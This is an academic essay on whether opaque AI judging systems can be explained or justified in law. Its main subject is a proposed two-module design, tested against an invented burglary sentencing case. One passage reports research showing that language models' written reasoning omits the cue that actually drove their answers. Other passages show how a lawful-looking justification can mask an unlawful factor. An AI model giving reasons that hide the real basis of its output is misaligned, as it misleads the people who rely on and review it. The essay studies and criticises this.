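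Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, asked 793 students in Switzerland whether an AI should be allowed to decide, without any human, if a person is guilty of an assault that caused minor injuries. Some descriptions said that the AI could empathise with the accused and the victim and that this influenced its decision. These descriptions raised acceptance by 0.45 points on a five-point scale, and by more among students who valued relationships with others. The scenario was futuristic, and Schenk notes wide agreement that AI has so far shown no sign of feelings. But the result suggests that people find a machine less strange when it seems more like a person. Watamura and colleagues similarly mention an earlier experiment in which participants trusted an empathetic robot judge as much as a human one.

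The sentencing program in the paper returns only a verdict. People can apply folk psychology much more readily to a chatbot that expresses sympathy and answers questions. They might find it less strange, though its decisions would be no easier to trace.

### The adding machine and the need for certainty

Brożek and colleagues introduce unpredictability by imagining an absurd machine, an extremely complex deep-learning system (one with many layers of adjustable numbers) whose only task is to add two whole numbers between 1 and 100. People have used it several million times, and it has never made a mistake. It is as opaque as any black box, but the authors think we would probably never question it, because it gives the answers we expect.

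Brożek and his co-authors explain this resistance by the human need for certainty, drawing largely on the psychologist Arie Kruglanski. People prefer habits that have worked and beliefs they already hold. When something doesn't fit, they feel curious, confused or anxious. These feelings can be useful. Einstein was uneasy that Mercury's orbit differed slightly from Newton's predictions, and the authors credit this unease with driving his search for general relativity. But the need for certainty also makes it hard to keep two conflicting hypotheses in mind, so people tend to settle on one too early. The same need makes them uneasy about an unexpected decision, whether it comes from a person, an algorithm or an oracle.

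People use machine learning because they hope it will make better decisions than they could. Brożek, Furman, Jakubiec and Kucharzyk infer that these decisions will be unexpected, and therefore unwelcome. They call this tension the unpredictability problem.

The adding machine does show that people can accept an opaque system, but its answers are easy to check. There are only 10,000 possible questions, and anyone with a pocket calculator can work out the right answers. If the machine answered 52 to 20 + 31, we would be surprised and rightly conclude that it had made a mistake. A surprising criminal sentence may also be a mistake, or it may reflect something that judges have overlooked, and we have no comparable way to check.

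Even tools that predict reoffending, whose predictions researchers can check, are far less reliable than an adding machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy. This is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a random person who goes on to reoffend or miss a court date than to a random person who does not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The tools therefore rank about three in ten such pairs the wrong way round. A judge who distrusts a surprising score from one of these tools may simply be aware of how often they err.

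It also doesn't follow that a system that decides better than judges will decide unexpectedly. It can improve on them by applying the same considerations every time, or by working faster. The paper opens with an AI that decides fairly simple cases to reduce judges' caseload, and a court would presumably want such a system to reach the decisions that everyone expects. Improvement and predictability do conflict in systems that search for patterns nobody has noticed, like the link between intelligence, unemployment and reoffending in the sentencing example.

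### Surprising, unforeseeable or unreliable

Brożek and colleagues mostly use "unpredictable" to mean that an outcome surprises people. The word could also mean that nobody can foresee what the system will decide, or that the system is often wrong. A system can be unpredictable in one of these senses but not another. A parole board that adds up points can reach a surprising result about a particular prisoner, though anyone could have calculated it in advance. A chess program can win nearly every game even though spectators can't foresee its moves. A tool that recommended prison for everyone would be completely foreseeable but very often wrong.

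Kandul and colleagues studied foreseeability separately from reliability. They had 119 students play a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. The students then watched the first half to three-quarters of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human, and earned money for correctly predicting whether each landing would succeed. The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often, but the students' predictions were right about nine percentage points more often for the human. When they knew who was flying, they recognised 65.9% of the human's failures but only 54.2% of the AI's, which is not much better than guessing.

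The difference was about as large when the students did not know who was flying, so prejudice against machines cannot explain it. The researchers attribute the difference to flying style. The human tried to steady the ship above the landing area and then descend, while the AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide across the ground between them. The students did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. Those who were better at landing the ship themselves were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

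Brożek and colleagues describe people who feel uneasy because a machine is unpredictable. The students in the spaceship game found the AI harder to predict but didn't realize it. A game is very different from a court, but the result suggests that we cannot rely on a judge to feel uneasy when she can no longer foresee a program's mistakes.

The law also has reasons to care about foreseeability that do not depend on emotion. Under the principle of legal certainty, people should be able to work out in advance how the law will treat them. Courts should also decide like cases alike. Comparing human and artificial judging, Winter notes that AI seems to promise greater legal certainty. Acceptance among Schenk's students rose by 0.26 points when they read that the AI always reached the same decision on the same facts.

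A program with fixed internal numbers can return the same sentence every time it gets the same inputs, which no judge can promise. But that only helps with cases that are identical in the data. A lawyer may see two burglars with the same record as alike, while the program treats them differently every time because of a pattern that involves intelligence and employment. If its owner retrains it on new cases, the same burglar could also get a different sentence in May than in April, with no change in the law. And many language models choose their words partly at random, so they may give different answers to the same inputs.

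It is hard to agree with Brożek and colleagues that unpredictability has little bearing on explainability in law. They argue that people may accept even an unpredictable decision if they have a simplified description of the algorithm and someone can justify the outcome afterwards. That may satisfy a defendant who is surprised by her sentence, but it doesn't help one who is still deciding whether to plead guilty, because she needs an explanation that lets her estimate what the program will recommend.

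### Understanding, trust and the feeling of both

The authors consider strangeness a bigger problem than opacity, so they would judge explanations more by how well they foster understanding and trust than by technical criteria. They also want researchers to test different kinds of explanation in different areas of law. There are good reasons for this approach, and the Court of Justice's objection to complex formulas also supports it.

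But people can feel that they understand something when they do not. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people who believe they can get an explanation of an algorithm feel that they understand it better, even if they never read the explanation. The researchers think that access makes people feel empowered, and that people mistake this feeling for understanding. The mistake can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. If the same happens with legal rights, a right to demand an explanation could reassure many people who never use it.

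An explanation can also make a decision seem fairer even if it contains almost no information. In one version of Henning and Langenbach's letters, the only reason given was that the authority had followed the applicable regulations. The applicant learned nothing about her case from this, but it raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points for automated decisions and about 0.4 for human ones. If we judged explanations only by the trust they produce, a court could improve its own by adding a similar sentence to every judgment.

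The authors' advice also doesn't follow from their account of why people resist machine decisions. Airlines may explain turbulence because passengers are nervous, but nobody would test an aircraft by asking whether the passengers feel calm. Even if people want explanations because algorithms are strange to them, they can still use those explanations to find mistakes, which only works if the explanations are true.

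Understanding is a better criterion than trust, provided that someone tests it and doesn't just ask people how much they understood. A researcher could give defendants the explanation, change one fact about the case, and ask them what the program would now recommend. Comparing their answers with the program's output would show whether they had learned anything about the program, and comparing their accuracy with their confidence would show whether they thought they understood it better than they did. This is still a psychological test, but an explanation that misdescribes the program will often fail it. The test would not catch every false explanation, because in Peters's example of correlated age and ethnicity, people given the wrong explanation could still pass.

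## Justification after the decision and the two-module proposal

Brożek and colleagues last take up the worry that a decision cannot count as justified if nobody can trace how it came about. They think this worry depends on a classical picture of legal reasoning, which they associate with Kant. In that picture, a judge deliberates consciously and then decides. Her decision is justified because she reached it through clearly structured reasoning that follows the rules of logic. An algorithm's decision cannot be justified in this way if it relies on a pattern nobody can retrace.

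Brożek, Furman, Jakubiec and Kucharzyk reply that judges' decisions are opaque too. Drawing on Brożek's *The Legal Mind* and a 2001 paper by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, they trace judges' unconscious decisions to social training and emotional reactions. On this account, reasons either come later, to defend the decision against criticism, or have only a limited influence on it. Haidt compared people who reason about morality to a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge looking for the truth. If people decide this way, they argue, a decision should be assessed only by whether someone can defend it afterwards, a standard that an algorithm's decision can meet as well as a judge's.

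### From how judges reason to what justifies a judgment

The psychology alone does not support this conclusion. Speeding would still be unlawful if most drivers did it. Likewise, if most judges find their reasons after deciding, many judgments may be less well justified than we thought. The legal philosopher Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues similarly in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that showing human judgments lack a proper basis would undermine the legal process as a whole, but would not justify handing it to machines.

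The authors could rely instead on legal theorists' distinction between discovering a decision and justifying it. A judge may first think of the outcome because of a hunch or a remark by her clerk, but whether her judgment is justified depends on the reasons she can give for it. Similarly, someone who guesses a theorem and finds the proof a year later has still proved it. On this view, it hardly matters how many decisions are unconscious.

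Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, find the same attitude in American appeal courts. An appeal judge reviews the reasons the trial judge gave. She does not ask whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor was really just favouring the police. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the act right. For example, John donates blood because he wants to know whether he has a contagious disease. That explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone at risk. They think that people affected by automated decisions need normative reasons. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, similarly holds that someone who asks why a system rejected her credit card application wants reasons and not only causes.

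Babic and colleagues admit an exception where the trial judge had accepted a bribe, which would concern an appeal court. This concession is important because the court would throw out the bribed judge's decision even if the written judgment were flawless. Similarly, in discrimination law, an employer who rejected an applicant because of her race usually cannot avoid liability by finding a lawful reason later. So a judge may start from a hunch, but some ways of reaching a decision make it unacceptable however good the reasons given for it are.

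The comparison with mathematics has another weakness. A proof supports a theorem and not its opposite, but legal reasons often support several outcomes. The facts of one burglary might justify three years in prison or five. If the offender gets five, the reasons don't explain why she didn't get three. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that many cases have no single right outcome, so whether the outcome is right depends partly on whether we can defend the process that produced it.

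### How the two modules would work

Brożek and colleagues propose a system that would imitate the mind as they describe it. It has three parts:

1. An intuitive module learns from large collections of past cases which decisions go with which kinds of legal problem. Given a new case, it proposes a decision.
2. A rational module looks for a legal justification of that decision. It uses a formal logic, for instance a defeasible one, whose rules allow exceptions. "Contracts are binding" would be such a rule, and the fact that one party was a child could defeat it.
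3. A feedback loop deals with decisions that the rational module cannot justify. It can veto them and make the intuitive module search again, or the two modules can adjust the proposal and test it until it passes.

Researchers in AI and law have mostly used such logics to get from rules and facts to a decision. Here the rational module works backwards, starting from the decision and searching for rules and facts that would support it. Brożek and his co-authors compare this to "analysis" in ancient Greek mathematics. As Pappus described it, the mathematician assumes she has already found what she is looking for, then asks what it would follow from, and repeats this until she reaches something known.

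Brożek et al. say that their proposal resembles post-hoc explanation but differs from it in two ways. The rational module looks for reasons that would justify the output, whether or not those reasons produced it, and the feedback loop can change the output.

### An invented sentencing case

Suppose a country's maximum sentence for burglary is five years in prison. The maximum rises to eight years for repeat offenders, unless they committed the earlier offence as a minor. Courts may not treat unemployment as a reason for a longer sentence. Anna, who is unemployed, has burgled a house. Her only previous conviction is for a burglary she committed at 16.

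The intuitive module proposes a six-year sentence. The rational module finds this lawful only if the higher maximum applies, which requires an earlier conviction. Anna has one, but she was a minor at the time, so an exception defeats the rule. No other rule permits six years, so the rational module vetoes the proposal.

The intuitive module then proposes a four-year sentence. This is below the ordinary maximum, and the rational module finds lawful grounds for a substantial sentence, since Anna planned the burglary and a family was asleep upstairs. The system returns the four-year sentence with those grounds.

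Suppose the learned pattern added eighteen months to Anna's sentence because she was unemployed. With a job, she would have got two and a half years instead of four, and the rational module would have justified that sentence on exactly the same grounds. The rational module checks whether the law can support the proposed sentence, but not why the intuitive module proposed it. The feedback loop would therefore catch a sentence the law doesn't allow, but would miss one that is within the law and was chosen for an unlawful reason.

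Running Anna's case again with a job added would expose the problem, but that means investigating what led the intuitive module to its decision, and the paper's theory of justification was meant to make this unnecessary. Deleting employment from the data might not help either, because the module could infer it from other details, such as Anna's income.

The example also suggests that the design would be most useful where the law leaves some discretion, but not too much. If the law fixes a parking fine at €50, the rational module will reject any other amount, but it could have worked out the fine without the intuitive module. If the law allows any sentence up to five years, the intuitive module has more to contribute, but almost any proposal will pass. The design looks more promising for a claim that depends on whether someone took "reasonable care", because past cases can help to apply the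 vague term and explicit rules can settle most of the rest.

### Programs that argue, and models that learn the wrong rule

Part of the rational module already exists in some form. Brożek and colleagues cite work by Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma, whose program defends a prediction by arguing from past cases, as lawyers do. One side of the argument cites a similar case with the same outcome, the other points out differences or cites a case that went the other way, and the first side replies. The program takes its precedents from the data used to train the model and does not examine the model's internal workings. It can therefore find a good argument for a prediction that the model made on different grounds. Unlike the proposed system, it cannot veto the prediction.

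Bei, Pomerenke and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI through the Learning of Arguments*, studied a way to avoid this gap. Their programs learn small rules with exceptions, can chain them into longer arguments, and make predictions by applying these rules directly. Bei and colleagues investigated whether a method designed for a small number of legal cases also works on much larger data sets. Such a program can still learn an unlawful rule, but a lawyer can find it by reading the rules, as long as there aren't too many.

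A model can decide nearly every case correctly and still have learned the wrong rule. Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, showed this in 1993 with neural networks trained on an invented welfare benefit. They were highly accurate although they had not learned all the conditions for receiving it. This can happen when applicants who fail one condition usually fail another too. Suppose a benefit is only for people over 65 with low savings, and almost all the younger applicants in the data have high savings. A model that uses only savings to decide will make few mistakes.

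Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, developed a test for this. It uses artificial decisions produced by a known rule, and sets of cases on which a model can do well only if it has learned a particular part of that rule. A test for age in the example above would use applicants who all have low savings and differ only in age. The researchers applied their method to a version of the welfare benefit and to Dutch tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm.

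The two-module system would work well for the welfare benefit. If the intuitive module ignored age and accepted a 40-year-old with low savings, the rational module would reject the decision because she was too young. It can do this because the rules settle every benefit case. Anna's sentence is not settled by rules, and nobody can build a complete test for it because no known formula gives the right number of years.

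Someone building the system today might use a language model as the rational module, since that would be easier than translating a whole area of law into logic. But a language model's stated reasons can leave out what drove its answer, as Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023. They gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models became more likely to choose the first option in new questions, but their written reasoning did not mention this pattern. Brożek and colleagues could reply that a justification need not match the cause of the decision. But it must still be valid, and a language model, unlike a formal logic, does not guarantee that its conclusions follow from the rules.

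A convincing account may not show that a model has learned anything. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, mention a study in which explanation programs produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. They still think explanations can be useful without reproducing how a model actually works. In another study they cite, radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. The highlighting made them more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. A judge could similarly look up a precedent that the rational module cited, but she would have nothing comparable to an X-ray to show her that four years was too long.

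### A similar proposal from medical ethics

Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu, who also co-wrote the paper with Babic, proposed a very similar system in 2026. Their "Justifiable AI" pairs a black box that makes recommendations with a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, that generates arguments for the recommendations. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further than Brożek and colleagues and argue that such a system leaves no reason to ask how the black box works.

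In their main example, Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would ruin his enjoyment of food, which is central to his culture and to what makes his life worth living. His doctor favours chemotherapy. The AI recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which is correlated with his preferences and his risk of side effects. If Dave learned only that his ethnicity had influenced the recommendation, he might reject good advice. An explanation from the second model of what he would lose through chemotherapy would help him more.

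The example works well because Dave can compare the argument with his own values. Anna cannot check the length of her sentence in this way, and she has a legitimate complaint if the system used a forbidden ground. Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss a case closer to hers, in which a bank's AI rejects Sam, a Black applicant, because his credit score of 680 is below 720. A threshold of 720 is reasonable, but the AI usually applies one of about 660 to similar white applicants. Each decision comes with an acceptable reason, so a banker who sees them one at a time may not notice the bias.

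Muralidharan and Savulescu would audit the justifications for consistency, and they argue that even a transparent model would need audits. This is a good answer when reasons contain numbers, because thresholds of 720 and 660 clearly conflict. But "She planned the burglary" is compatible with a sentence of either two and a half years or four. Auditors could still compare the sentences of employed and unemployed offenders, if they thought to check employment and had enough similar cases. They might then be able to show that the system was biased, but not that it had added eighteen months to Anna's sentence.

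Muralidharan and Savulescu also expect the second model to expose mistakes, because an argument for a wrong decision must contain a false claim or a bad inference that an expert might notice. But in Anna's case, every stated reason is true and four years is within the legal range. Muralidharan and Savulescu's system only advises a person, who makes the decision. If that person considers the argument and acts on it, it becomes their actual reason, even though it played no part in the system's recommendation. A two-module system that issued judgments without a judge would not have this advantage.

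### Whose reasons a court should examine

In their 2023 article *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi object to the idea that machines and minds are equally inscrutable. They agree that an official's brain chemistry is irrelevant, but they think courts want to know what considerations she actually had in mind. On their view, administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, which black boxes do not supply.

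Sarid and Ben-Zvi's best example is *Department of Commerce v New York*, in which the US Supreme Court reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The government said it needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court found this reason contrived and sent the decision back, because the law requires "genuine justifications". It did so even though it accepted that the government had the power to ask the question and could reasonably have chosen to. Sarid and Ben-Zvi admit that people sometimes give false reasons, but point out that courts can investigate where there is strong evidence of bad faith. They also accept that the benefits of using inscrutable algorithms may often outweigh the drawbacks.

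Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that an official's motives are hidden and may have nothing to do with what justifies the decision. An official asked to explain a decision has to reconstruct the institution's reasons, not her own. If an AI can supply justifying reasons as well as people can, Slosser and Olsen see no further objection. They suggest judging its explanations by something like a Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine's answers from a person's.

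They are probably right that a tax office's reasons are not the private thoughts of the clerk who signs the letter. But institutions can also give false reasons, as one did in the census case. A Turing test would not have helped there, since a contrived reason can be as well written as a genuine one, and it wouldn't detect Anna's extra eighteen months either.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi raises a more basic objection. He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts every judgment word for word from patterns in earlier texts. Suppose it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. Its output contains the same legal reasons a human judge would have written, but it produced them because certain words tend to follow others, which is no reason for Tom to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that all AI built on correlations has this defect, however accurate it becomes, and that adding a justification afterwards does not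 remove it. Having a human judge review every case from scratch might remove it, but would also make the machine redundant, and an overworked judge might simply approve the machine's decisions.

This objection probably does not defeat the two-module system. Ebrahimi Afrouzi deliberately sets a low standard. A decision needs to be based only partly on normative material, and mechanically applying a rule is enough. The rational module applies rules, and those rules are why Anna did not get six years. His argument covers systems that decide by correlation, and a defeasible logic does not decide that way. However, passing his test proves little, since he says even a tyrant's whims would pass. He also concedes that juries are a difficult case for him, because they return verdicts without giving reasons and many legal systems accept them.

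### What the feedback loop adds

Peters objected to explanation programs because their explanations, unlike the reasons people give, do not influence later decisions. The feedback loop partly answers this objection, because a failed justification changes the decision in the case at hand. But once the rational module has accepted a four-year sentence for Anna because she planned the burglary, nothing in the paper's sketch requires the system to treat the next planned burglary the same way.

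Engineers could add such an obligation. They might store each justification as a precedent that the rational module has to follow or distinguish, much as a court would. This would bind the system more reliably than a wish to seem consistent binds a judge, though only as tightly as the stated reasons allow. They could also retrain the intuitive module on rejected proposals. It would then learn to avoid sentences above the maximum, but the retraining wouldn't teach it to stop using unemployment as a factor, because the rational module never rejected a sentence for that.

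Reasons found afterwards might satisfy a court's duty to give reasons, but probably not a person's right to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to their data, which the Court of Justice recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If a company used a two-module system to refuse loans, it could truthfully describe the rules and vetoes as part of that procedure, but the intuitive module would be part of it too. A customer whose postcode had lowered her score would need to know that, even if the rational module had found a good reason to refuse her.
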